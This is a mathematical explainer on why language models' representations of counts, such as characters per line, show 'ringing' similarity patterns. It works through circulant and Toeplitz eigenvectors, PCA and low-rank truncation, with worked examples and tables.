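# Ringing in low-dimensional codes for counts and positions

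## How a model can represent a count, and the claim about ringing

Ringing is a pattern in the way neural networks represent ordered quantities, such as the number of characters in a line of text or the years of a century. A network represents each value as a vector (a list of numbers), and neighbouring values have similar vectors. As two values move apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. In a table with one row and one column for each value, the similarities form a strong diagonal with fainter stripes beside it. The name comes from signal processing, where a system "rings" if it responds to a sharp peak with an oscillation that dies away. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described the pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They explained it as the result of fitting a simple arrangement of similarities into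 too few dimensions. An archival version followed in January 2026.

### Where a model keeps a count

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, which compute a long vector for each token. Each layer applies a linear map to this vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

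Room in the residual stream is scarce. A single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every layer has to communicate through the same stream, so Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth. They also point out that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it makes sense to study a representation through the angles between its vectors.

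The count comes from the line-breaking task. Much of the text that models train on has a fixed maximum line width. To predict a newline, a model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the width is 50 and the line has 42 characters. Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51 and has to go on the next line. The model receives only token numbers, without character counts.

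### Three codes for the numbers 1 to 150

The simplest code stores the count *c* as *c* times a fixed vector *u*, so all counts share one direction and larger counts give longer vectors. The vector *u* must be long enough to keep neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, distinguishable despite noise, and the vector for 150 must then be 150 times as long. Transformers handle this range of lengths badly because they usually rescale the stream before each layer reads it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for instance, describes such a normalisation before every block. Rescaling would make the vectors for all counts identical if the stream held nothing else. Even with other content present, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the whole range of counts spans at most 180 degrees.

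Storing numbers along one direction also makes it awkward to detect when two of them match. If the count *c* and the line width *w* are both stored as lengths along that direction, their inner product is proportional to *c* times *w*. The product grows steadily as the line fills up, with no distinctive change when *c* gets close to *w*.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, prove a related limit on reading out which value is present. It applies to a readout that scores each candidate answer by an inner product, with no added constants. If answer *j* has readout vector *r*ⱼ, its score is *c* times (*u* · *r*ⱼ), so the same *j* scores highest whatever the value of *c*. Adding a second coordinate that is always 1 removes this limit. The count becomes (*c*, 1), and if answer *j* has readout vector (2*j*, −*j*²), its score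 is 2*cj* − *j*². This equals *c*² − (*c* − *j*)², which is largest at *j* = *c*. The readout can therefore identify every value on a straight line, provided the line misses the origin. However, small errors can change the answer with this readout, and an error of about a third of one per cent in the constant coordinate is enough to turn 150 into 149.

One direction is enough for some tasks. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lay on a curve in its activations, but the model compared them largely along single directions, and changing the activations along those directions changed its answer. This task requires only the order of the numbers. The argument that one direction is not enough applies to tasks like line-breaking, where the model has to distinguish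 42 from 43 and detect when two quantities are nearly equal.

At the other extreme, each count could have its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so that no two counts would interfere. This takes 150 dimensions, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 18 open models whose residual streams have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions. One count would therefore take up roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the stream, and line-breaking requires several such quantities. The code also loses the order of the numbers. The vector for 42 is as far from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 142, so a nearly correct count gives the model no advantage over a badly wrong one.

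A curve in a few dimensions, like a bent wire with the numbers marked along it, falls between these two. All the vectors can have about the same length. Neighbours are close together but distinguishable, and bending lets a longer curve fit in the same space. A linear map can also rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes their inner product peak when the two are a set distance apart. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count on such a curve, mostly within six dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a helix-like one in the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

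### Similarity matrices and principal components

The similarity matrix of such a curve contains everything about its shape except how it is rotated. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of the vectors for values *i* and *j*, so it is also called a Gram matrix. Here is a small made-up example with five values and three dimensions.

| Value | Vector | with 1 | with 2 | with 3 | with 4 | with 5 |
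|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −4, 2) | 36 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | (4, −2, −1) | 22 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | (4, 0, −2) | 12 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | (4, 2, −1) | 6 | 13 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | (4, 4, 2) | 4 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 36 |

Value 2 has a larger inner product with value 1 (22) than with itself (21), but only because the vector for 1 is longer. Dividing each entry by the lengths of its two vectors removes that effect and gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. The cosines in the first row are 1, 0.80, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.11.

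An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. For the table above, (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 40. Multiplying the first row by it gives −80, which is 40 times −2, and the other rows work the same way. Two more eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −2, −1, 2), have eigenvalues 80 and 14, and the remaining eigenvalues are zero. The number of non-zero eigenvalues, here three, is the rank of the matrix, and it equals the number of dimensions occupied by the vectors whose dot products make up the table. Like every Gram matrix, this one has no negative eigenvalues, which makes it positive semidefinite.

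An eigenvector of a similarity matrix has one entry for each value of the count, so one can plot it against the count as a profile. In the example, the profiles are a constant, a straight slope and a single dip.

Rank-*k* truncation stores the same values in fewer dimensions by keeping only the *k* largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard result that the new table has the smallest total squared error possible with *k* dimensions. Dropping the eigenvalue 14 from the example flattens the curve into a straight line and changes the first row from 36, 22, 12, 6, 4 to 32, 24, 16, 8, 0.

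Principal component analysis (PCA) arrives at much the same place from another direction. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define it as the construction of new, uncorrelated variables that capture as much of the variance as possible, one after another. In practice one subtracts the average vector from all the vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the best direction at right angles to that, and so on. The link to the similarity matrix takes three lines of algebra. Let the columns of *X* be the *n* vectors after subtracting the average. Their Gram matrix, called the centred Gram matrix, is *X*ᵀ*X*, and the principal directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix *XX*ᵀ/*n*. Take an eigenvector *e* of the centred Gram matrix, of length 1 and with a positive eigenvalue λ:

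*X*ᵀ*X* *e* = λ*e*

Multiply both sides by *X*:

*XX*ᵀ(*Xe*) = λ(*Xe*)

So *Xe* is a principal direction, and its length is √λ. To get the coordinates of all the points along it, take their inner products with *Xe* and divide by that length:

*X*ᵀ(*Xe*)/√λ = λ*e*/√λ = √λ *e*

The PCA coordinates are the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the example, subtracting the average vector (4, 0, 0) removes the constant eigenvector and leaves the other two unchanged. Across the five values, the first principal component is then −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and the second is 2, −1, −2, −1, 2. These are the vectors' original second and third coordinates. If the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix are wave-shaped, a PCA plot of the vectors it was computed from will show waves too.

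### The claim

Gurnee and colleagues argue that ringing follows from a reasonable aim and a shortage of dimensions. Their argument has five steps.

1. A good code for counts makes each count similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to the rest. The neighbours share some similarity because the model's own estimate of the count is a little blurred.
2. The similarity matrix of such a code is banded: its entries are far from zero only near the diagonal.
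3. The eigenvectors of a banded matrix of this kind are waves across the range of counts, and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues.
4. With 150 dimensions a model could reproduce the matrix exactly. With five or six it can keep only a few slow waves, and the best choice in the squared-error sense is rank-*k* truncation.
5. A few slow waves cannot add up to a narrow peak that drops to zero and stays there. Their sum overshoots into negative values and comes back up, as a Fourier series does when one cuts it short.

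Their illustration uses 150 unit vectors arranged around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours. When they keep only the top five eigenvectors, the cosines between the projected vectors ring.

The second step restates the first. On a circle, the third is a theorem, and the overshoot in the fifth can be calculated. But the first step is a hypothesis about what training rewards, and the fourth assumes that training ends up near the least-squares optimum, even though a language model's training objective does not include similarity matrices. A character count also starts at 1 and does not wrap round from 150 to the beginning, so the mathematics for a circle describes a similar but different problem.

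### Ringing and ripple

Gurnee and colleagues also use the word "ripple", which describes the shape of the curve, while "ringing" describes a table of similarities. In a PCA plot, the curve twists back and forth instead of running straight because its coordinates along the higher principal components rise and fall as the count grows. Ripple and ringing appear together in their construction, so the two are easy to confuse.

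The five vectors above lie on a curve that bends, but their similarities do not ring. The second principal component falls from 2 to −2 and climbs back, while the cosines between the vector for value 1 and the others fall steadily to 0.11. A regression would not reveal the bend, because the first principal component alone gives the value exactly.

The result also depends on whether one subtracts the average vector before computing the cosines. Subtracting it changes the cosines with the vector for value 1 to 1, 0.60, −0.45, −1 and −0.60, so they now fall below zero and rise again. This moves the point from which the angles are measured but leaves the vectors' positions relative to one another unchanged. A twisting curve in a PCA plot is therefore evidence only of ripple, and it is hard to interpret a report of ringing without knowing whether the average was subtracted first.

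## Why the eigenvectors of a neighbour-only similarity matrix are waves

Gurnee and colleagues' argument depends on the eigenvectors of a banded similarity matrix being waves, ordered from lowest frequency to highest. On a circle, a short symmetry argument shows that they are waves. On a line, they are exactly waves for the narrowest band and approximately waves for wider ones, and this description needs correcting if the band widens as the count grows.

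### Values on a circle

Suppose *n* values are evenly spaced round a circle, and the similarity of two values depends only on the number of steps between them. The similarity profile is the list *s*(0), *s*(1), and so on, where *s*(*k*) is the similarity of two values *k* steps apart. The similarity matrix is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A Toeplitz matrix also has constant diagonals, but its rows need not wrap round.

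Renaming every value as the next one round the circle leaves all the distances the same, so it leaves the matrix unchanged. Let *P* be the shift, which turns the list (*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ) into (*v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, *v*₁). As *What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) explains, every circulant matrix is a combination of powers of the shift. For a symmetric profile it is

*S* = *s*(0)*I* + *s*(1)(*P* + *P*⁻¹) + *s*(2)(*P*² + *P*⁻²) + …

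where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. If the shift only multiplies a list by a number, then every term in this sum does too, and so does *S*. The eigenvectors of the shift are therefore eigenvectors of every circulant matrix.

In an eigenvector of the shift, each entry is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number *z*. After *n* steps we return to the first entry, so *z*ⁿ = 1. The solutions are the complex numbers *z* = cos θ + i sin θ, where i is the square root of −1, θ = 2π*k*/*n* and *k* is a whole number. The *j*-th entry is then *z*ʲ = cos *j*θ + i sin *j*θ, so the eigenvector is a wave that completes *k* cycles around the circle, called a discrete Fourier mode.

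To get the eigenvalue, multiply one row of *S* by a mode. The values *d* steps ahead and *d* steps behind contribute *s*(*d*)(*z*ᵈ + *z*⁻ᵈ) between them, which is 2*s*(*d*) cos *d*θ. If the band reaches *m* neighbours on each side, the total is

*f*(θ) = *s*(0) + 2*s*(1) cos θ + 2*s*(2) cos 2θ + … + 2*s*(*m*) cos *m*θ

Gray (2006) shows in *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices* that the eigenvalues of a circulant matrix are the discrete Fourier transform of its first row. All circulant matrices of a given size have the same eigenvectors, so choosing a different first row changes only the eigenvalues.

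A wave with *k* cycles and one with *n* − *k* have the same eigenvalue, because the cosines in *f* are the same for both. Combining the two complex modes gives a real cosine and a real sine with that eigenvalue. The constant list and, for even *n*, the list that alternates between 1 and −1 have no such partner (Strang, *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, 1999). Any mixture of a cosine and sine from the same pair is also an eigenvector, so the crests can fall anywhere, as expected on a circle with no special point. The same theorem applies to the months in word-embedding models, which give each word a vector based on the words it appears with. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that the principal components should be cosine and sine pairs, scaled by the square roots of the Fourier coefficients.

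If six values lie on a circle, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself, ½ to each neighbour and 0 to the rest, then *f*(θ) = 1 + cos θ and the eigenvalues are 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. One of the eigenvectors for 1.5 is the slow wave (1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½). Multiplying the first row of the matrix by this vector gives 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, which is 1.5 times the vector's first entry.

The slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because multiplying a vector by the matrix replaces each entry with a weighted sum over its neighbourhood. A slow wave hardly changes across the band, so the terms add up, while a fast wave has positive and negative entries within the band that largely cancel. This reasoning requires a profile without negative entries, and it puts only the slowest waves in strict order, because *f* can have small bumps among the fast ones.

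### Which bands are possible

No set of vectors can have a flat band of similarities, with a cosine of 1 between neighbouring values and 0 between all others, although that is the simplest reading of "similar only to its neighbours". If the vectors for 41 and 42 point the same way, and so do those for 42 and 43, then those for 41 and 43 must also point the same way. The flat band would need them to be at right angles.

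The eigenvalues show the same contradiction. For a flat band with one neighbour on each side, *f*(θ) = 1 + 2 cos θ, which is negative for waves with θ above 120 degrees. With six values, the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue −1. If six vectors had these similarities, adding them with alternating signs would give a vector with squared length 6 × (−1) = −6. A squared length cannot be negative, so a similarity matrix has to be positive semidefinite.

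Reducing the similarity between neighbours from 1 to ρ gives *f*(θ) = 1 + 2ρ cos θ, whose lowest possible value is 1 − 2ρ. A band with one neighbour on each side therefore has no negative eigenvalues, however many values are encoded, as long as ρ is at most ½, which means neighbouring vectors are at least 60 degrees apart.

A triangular band, whose similarity falls in equal steps, is always possible. To build one, give each value a vector with *m* + 1 ones in consecutive slots and zeros elsewhere, and move the block of ones along by one slot for each new value. Two values *d* steps apart share *m* + 1 − *d* slots, or none once *d* exceeds *m*. Dividing by *m* + 1 gives cosines of 1 − *d*/(*m* + 1). On a circle with at least 2*m* + 1 slots, the eigenvalues are

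*f*(θ) = [sin((*m* + 1)θ/2) / sin(θ/2)]² / (*m* + 1)

which is a square divided by a positive number and so never negative.

A similar test works on a line. Gray proves that the eigenvalues of a symmetric Toeplitz matrix lie between the minimum and maximum of *f*, and that the smallest eigenvalue approaches the minimum as the matrix grows. So a banded profile is possible for ranges of every length exactly when *f* is never negative. A short range also allows some profiles for which *f* is negative in places. With three values, for example, ρ can be as high as 0.71, with the outer two vectors at right angles and the middle one halfway between them.

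The condition also limits how sharply similarity can drop. If neighbouring counts have a cosine of 0.9, their vectors are about 26 degrees apart. Angles between successive vectors can at most add up, so counts three steps apart, such as 42 and 45, are at most 78 degrees apart and still have a cosine of at least 0.2. The target in Gurnee and colleagues' toy model is subject to the same limit, because they get their 150 vectors by taking the square root of the similarity matrix. If the matrix had a negative eigenvalue, that step could not produce real vectors with the right inner products.

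### Values on a line

On a line, the values at the ends have neighbours on one side only. Take the narrowest band, with 1 on the diagonal, ρ on either side of it and zeros elsewhere. Away from the ends, an eigenvector has to satisfy

ρ*v*ⱼ₋₁ + *v*ⱼ + ρ*v*ⱼ₊₁ = λ*v*ⱼ

The wave *v*ⱼ = sin(*j*θ + φ), where φ shifts it sideways, satisfies the equation for any φ, because the two entries next to *v*ⱼ add up to 2 cos θ times *v*ⱼ. Its eigenvalue is λ = 1 + 2ρ cos θ, the same formula as on the circle. We still need to find which waves satisfy the conditions at the ends.

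The first row of the matrix gives *v*₁ + ρ*v*₂ = λ*v*₁. The general equation would have an extra term ρ*v*₀, so the two agree if there is an imaginary entry *v*₀ equal to zero. That makes φ = 0. In the same way, the last row requires *v*ₙ₊₁ = 0, so sin((*n* + 1)θ) = 0 and θ = π*k*/(*n* + 1). The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are

*v*ⱼ = sin(π*kj*/(*n* + 1)),  λ = 1 + 2ρ cos(π*k*/(*n* + 1)),  *k* = 1, 2, …, *n*

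These *n* eigenvalues are all different, so there are no others. Each sine now has its own eigenvalue because the ends fix where the wave starts. *Discrete versus continuous* (2026) calls it well known that the discrete sine transform diagonalises matrices of this shape. With five values and ρ = ½, the largest eigenvalue is 1.87, and its eigenvector is a single hump, (0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.5).

Cosines come from a closely related matrix, the Laplacian of a path graph, which is a row of *n* points with each joined to the next. The Laplacian has −1 beside the diagonal and 2 on it, except for a 1 at each end. Multiplying it by a list gives, for each entry, the sum of its differences from its neighbours. The first row gives *v*₁ − *v*₂, while the general rule would give −*v*₀ + 2*v*₁ − *v*₂. These agree if *v*₀ = *v*₁, so the wave has to be level halfway between positions 0 and 1. A cosine centred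 there does this, and the same condition at the other end fixes its frequency:

*v*ⱼ = cos(π*k*(*j* − ½)/*n*),  λ = 2 − 2 cos(π*k*/*n*),  *k* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1

Strang derives the discrete cosine transform as the eigenvectors of a matrix of differences, the Laplacian. JPEG uses this transform to compress images in blocks of eight by eight pixels. Slow waves have the smallest eigenvalues in the Laplacian and the largest in the similarity matrix, because they change little between neighbours.

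Multiplying the Laplacian by −ρ and adding 1 + 2ρ to each diagonal entry gives a similarity matrix with the same cosine eigenvectors. This matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ρ beside it, like the matrix that gave sines, except that its first and last diagonal entries are 1 + ρ. Changing only these two entries therefore replaces the sines with cosines. If both entries are *c*, the first row matches the general equation when *v*₀ = ((*c* − 1)/ρ)*v*₁. Three choices of *c* give simple waves, all with eigenvalues 1 + 2ρ cos θ.

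| Diagonal entry at each end | Imaginary entry beyond the end | Eigenvectors | Allowed θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | sin(*j*θ) | π*k*/(*n* + 1), from *k* = 1 |
| 1 + ρ | a copy of the end entry | cos((*j* − ½)θ) | π*k*/*n*, from *k* = 0 |
| 1 − ρ | the end entry with its sign reversed | sin((*j* − ½)θ) | π*k*/*n*, from *k* = 1 |

Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a vector, so vectors of equal length give sines. Cosines require slightly longer vectors at the two ends, as if the similarity to the missing neighbour had been added to the end value's diagonal entry. Values of *c* between those in the table give waves with other starting points. Other profiles can also give intermediate cases. For example, Karkada and colleagues show that an exponentially decaying profile gives waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers.

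The cosine family includes the constant list, which PCA removes when it subtracts the average vector. This leaves the other cosines unchanged. The first principal component is then half a wave, running steadily from one extreme to the other. The second is a full wave, and the third is a wave and a half.

None of the sine eigenvectors is constant. The slowest is a single hump, and subtracting the average changes it. The first principal component is then the full sine wave, which starts near zero, rises, falls through zero and returns, so no principal component increases steadily with the count. For 150 values, changing two of the matrix's 22,500 entries is enough to produce this difference, because the slowest waves have nearly equal eigenvalues.

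### Wider bands

A band that covers several neighbours on each side generally has no such simple solution. Gray notes that a banded Toeplitz matrix differs from a circulant one only in its corners. If the band reaches six neighbours on each side, the two matrices differ in 42 of the 22,500 entries for 150 values. Both give the same equation in the interior, but the end conditions of the banded matrix usually make exact solutions intractable. Gray uses the similarity between the two matrices to prove that their eigenvalues approach the same distribution as the number of values grows. Those theorems describe averages over all the eigenvalues, so they do not determine the shapes of the few leading eigenvectors.

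If we substitute *v*ⱼ = *z*ʲ into the interior equation again, but don't require *z*ⁿ = 1, each eigenvalue λ allows 2*m* values of *z*. *Spectra and pseudospectra of non-Hermitian Toeplitz operators* (2025) uses the same count for a broader class of matrices. When the band is symmetric, the values come in pairs, *z* and 1/*z*. A pair with |*z*| = 1 gives a wave, and any other pair gives two terms, one decaying with distance from the left end and the other with distance from the right. For the largest eigenvalues of a triangular band, one pair gives a wave and the other 2*m* − 2 values give decaying terms.

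Those extra terms come from the ends. The first row is missing *m* neighbours, so the *m* fictitious entries *v*₀, *v*₋₁, …, *v*₁₋ₘ must be zero. A single slow wave cannot be zero at several consecutive positions, so the extra terms cancel it there. Further from the ends, they fade and leave a pure sinusoid.

A triangular band with entries 3, 2 and 1 shows how quickly this happens. With *w* = *z* + 1/*z*, the equation for *z* becomes (*w* + 1)² = λ, so *w* is either √λ − 1 or −√λ − 1. Near the largest possible eigenvalue, 9, the first solution gives a slow wave, and the second gives a term with *z* ≈ −0.27, which changes sign and shrinks almost fourfold at every step. Even with only five values, the leading eigenvector is about (0.59, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.59), close to the hump for the narrowest band.

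*Eigenvalues of the tetradiagonal Toeplitz matrices with diagonals 1, 0, 0, 1* (2026) gives a similar exact formula for the eigenvectors of another banded matrix, which has four diagonals. The main part of the formula is a cosine plus an exponential term. Unlike a similarity matrix, this matrix is not symmetric.

*On the asymptotics of all eigenvalues of Hermitian Toeplitz band matrices*, by Böttcher, Grudsky and Maksimenko, gives formulas for each eigenvalue of a symmetric band matrix as the matrix grows, provided *f* rises once and falls once. *Asymptotics of eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Toeplitz matrices* (2017), a survey by Böttcher, Bogoya and colleagues, describes the study of individual eigenvalues and eigenvectors as a new field.

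These waves require the matrix to be symmetric. Dai, Geary and Kadanoff (2009), in *Asymptotics of eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Toeplitz matrices*, studied a family of asymmetric Toeplitz matrices and found eigenvectors that decay exponentially across the whole range. For a symmetric band of fixed width, the end regions take up a smaller share of the range as the number of values grows, and the slow eigenvectors approach plain sines. If the band covers a large part of the range, hardly any of the range is far from an end, so "sinusoidal away from the ends" means little.

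### Bands that widen with the count

All of this assumes that the band has the same width everywhere, which is not true in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues found that features and probes for larger counts respond to wider ranges, a pattern they call dilation. The similarity between 20 and 30 then differs from that between 120 and 130, so the entries along a diagonal vary and the matrix is no longer Toeplitz.

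To model dilation, one can place the counts on a ruler with the larger ones closer together, and let similarity depend on distance along it. If a count's position is its logarithm, for example, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. With values spaced evenly along the ruler, the matrix would be Toeplitz again and its eigenvectors would be approximately ordinary waves. Plotted against the count, such a wave would stretch out as the count grows, with crests at, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80.

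But the actual matrix has one row for every count, so large counts are crowded together on the ruler and carry more weight. If the band's width changes slowly, we can treat each stretch of the range as a small Toeplitz matrix with its own *f*. An eigenvector has a single eigenvalue along its whole length, so its frequency must change with the local width. Suppose a triangular band reaches four neighbours at small counts and nine at large ones. A wave with eigenvalue 2 then repeats about every 10 counts in the narrow part and every 15 or 16 in the wide part.

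Eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues oscillate over only part of the range. In this example, *f* cannot exceed 5 where the band is narrow but goes up to 10 where it is wide, so an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6 can oscillate only where the band is wide enough, and it fades out towards the small counts.

Even slight widening has this effect when the band is narrow. With 150 values on a circle and a triangular band reaching six neighbours on each side, the largest eigenvalues are 7, 6.95 and 6.81, counting each pair once. Widening the band by one neighbour on each side raises the largest eigenvalue from 7 to 8, which is far more than the gaps between those eigenvalues. On a line where the band gradually widens by that much towards large counts, the leading eigenvectors are concentrated at large counts, so keeping only a few of them would leave the smallest counts with very short vectors.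 The effect is weaker for a wider band because the eigenvalues of the slow waves are further apart.

These eigenvectors have no general formula. Khan (2025), in *GLT matrix-sequences and few emblematic applications*, describes a theory of "locally Toeplitz" matrices, which adds a weight that varies with position. The theory predicts how the eigenvalues are distributed but not the shapes of the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues also lacked a formula for the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced on the map, so they computed the eigenvectors numerically from a model in which similarity depends only on distance. The leading eigenvectors still varied slowly from place to place. The leading components of the states' representations in word embeddings and language models looked much the same.

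For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components captured at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, even though Fourier components do not account for dilation. Plain waves therefore approximate the measured curve well, but the comparison does not separate the effect of dilation from that of the ends.

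## How cutting the matrix to low rank produces ringing

A model with only five or six dimensions for a count has to drop most of the waves in a banded similarity matrix. If the dropped waves still have large eigenvalues, the similarities produced by the remaining waves swing below zero and back.

### The best approximation in few dimensions

The theorem behind rank-*k* truncation comes from the study of mental tests. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, began with a table of many people's scores on several tests. Psychologists assumed that a few underlying abilities could account for most of such a table, which means that a table of low rank comes close to it. Eckart and Young asked which table of a given rank comes closest, measuring the error by the sum of the squared differences between entries, all weighted equally.

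Their solution writes each matrix as a sum of simple patterns of rank one, each with a strength that is never negative. For a similarity matrix, the patterns come from the eigenvectors and the strengths are the eigenvalues. Call the target's strengths λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and the approximation's strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, of which only *k* may differ from zero. At the best approximation, no small rotation of its patterns can reduce the error. Eckart and Young showed that this forces the two matrices to share the same patterns, so the squared error becomes

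(λ₁ − μ₁)² + (λ₂ − μ₂)² + (λ₃ − μ₃)² + …

Matching values of μ can remove only *k* of these terms, and removing the largest leaves the smallest error. That error is the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues. In the five-value example from the first section, dropping the eigenvalue 14 should therefore give an error of 14² = 196. The changes in the first row were 4, −2, −4, −2 and 4, whose squares add up to 56, and the squared changes in all five rows add up to 196.

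Truncating a positive semidefinite target leaves it positive semidefinite, but a target with negative eigenvalues, such as a flat band, needs an extra step. According to Boyd's *Low Rank Approximation and Extremal Gain Problems*, deleting every term with a negative eigenvalue gives the nearest positive semidefinite matrix. If the matrix is also limited to *k* dimensions, the sum of squares above shows that the nearest one keeps the *k* largest positive eigenvalues, even if some negative ones are larger in magnitude.

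Eckart and Young also proved that the best low-rank approximation to a set of vectors gives the best approximation of the same rank to their Gram matrix, the table of their similarities. We can therefore compress either the vectors or the table and get the same similarities.

The best approximation is unique unless the last eigenvalue kept equals the first one dropped. This can happen on a circle, because the waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. An even rank splits a pair, so the similarities depend on where the values lie as well as how far apart they are. An odd rank such as five keeps the constant and two complete pairs.

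Weighting all errors equally is an assumption. If confusing 42 with 43 hurts a model's performance more than confusing 42 with 120, a weighted error would be a more accurate objective, but the weighted problem has no general solution in terms of eigenvectors.

### Cutting the Fourier series of the profile

On a circle of *n* values, let λₚ now stand for the eigenvalue of the waves with *p* cycles. The cosine and sine in a pair, scaled to length 1, are √(2/*n*) cos *j*θ and √(2/*n*) sin *j*θ, with θ = 2π*p*/*n*. Together they contribute to the entry in row *i* and column *j* the amount

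(2λₚ/*n*)(cos *i*θ cos *j*θ + sin *i*θ sin *j*θ) = (2λₚ/*n*) cos((*i* − *j*)θ)

This depends only on the distance *d* between the two values. Writing φ = 2π*d*/*n* for that distance as an angle and adding up all the waves gives the whole similarity profile:

*s*(*d*) = (1/*n*)[λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos φ + 2λ₂ cos 2φ + 2λ₃ cos 3φ + …]

This is the Fourier series of the profile, so dropping eigenvalues from the matrix cuts the series short. (For even *n* the fastest wave has no partner and counts once.) If we keep five dimensions and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, the series stops after cos 2φ. The error at each distance, meaning the new similarity minus the target, is

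−(2/*n*)[λ₃ cos 3φ + λ₄ cos 4φ + λ₅ cos 5φ + …]

The error is a sum of waves that each complete at least three cycles around the circle, so it must change sign at least three times between a value and the point opposite it. Suppose it changed sign only twice, at the angles α and β. The product (cos φ − cos α)(cos φ − cos β) changes sign at the same two places, so the error times this product never changes sign and cannot add up to zero around the circle. But the product expands into a constant, a cos φ term and a cos 2φ term, which are all orthogonal to every wave in the error, so the total must be zero, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out one sign change or none.

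So the error always oscillates, whatever the target, but the similarity need not go negative. Beyond the edge of a band, the target is zero, so the similarity equals the error and is negative wherever the error is. If the target has long positive tails, they can keep the similarity positive despite the same oscillation.

A line adds a complication. With the cosine eigenvectors of the previous section, the contribution of one wave to the entry in row *i* and column *j* is

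(λₚ/*n*)[cos(π*p*(*i* − *j*)/*n*) + cos(π*p*(*i* + *j* − 1)/*n*)]

The first cosine depends on the distance between *i* and *j*, as on a circle. The second depends on the distance from *i* to a mirror image of *j* beyond the end of the line, so the stripes change along the range. The resolution is about the same for both, because five cosines on a line reach two cycles across the range and five dimensions on a circle reach two cycles around it.

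### A worked example with 150 values

Gurnee and colleagues' illustration with 150 vectors on a circle is an example of this truncation. As they explain in their appendix, the inner products of the projected vectors are exactly the entries of the truncated matrix.

A triangular band lets us follow the numbers by hand. Let the similarity of two values *d* steps apart be 1 − *d*/15 up to 15 steps and zero beyond. The formula for a triangular band gives

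λₚ = [sin(π*p*/10) / sin(π*p*/150)]² / 15

For *p* = 0 the eigenvalue is 15, the sum of a row. For one cycle, sin 18° divided by sin 1.2° is 14.76, and squaring this and dividing by 15 gives an eigenvalue of 14.5. The eigenvalues for two, three and four cycles are 13.1, 11.1 and 8.6. All 150 eigenvalues add up to 150, because every diagonal entry is 1. Rank 5 keeps 15.0, 14.5 twice and 13.1 twice, which add up to 70.3, or 47 per cent of the total. The largest dropped eigenvalue, 11.1, is almost three quarters of the largest one kept.

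The truncated profile is

0.100 + 0.194 cos φ + 0.175 cos 2φ

At distance zero it equals 0.47, so each vector has lost about half its squared length. The loss is the same all round the circle, and dividing by 0.47 turns the inner products into cosines:

0.213 + 0.413 cos φ + 0.374 cos 2φ

| Distance | Target | Five waves | Error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.47 | −0.53 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | −0.22 | 0.96 |
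| 10 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 44 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 55 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

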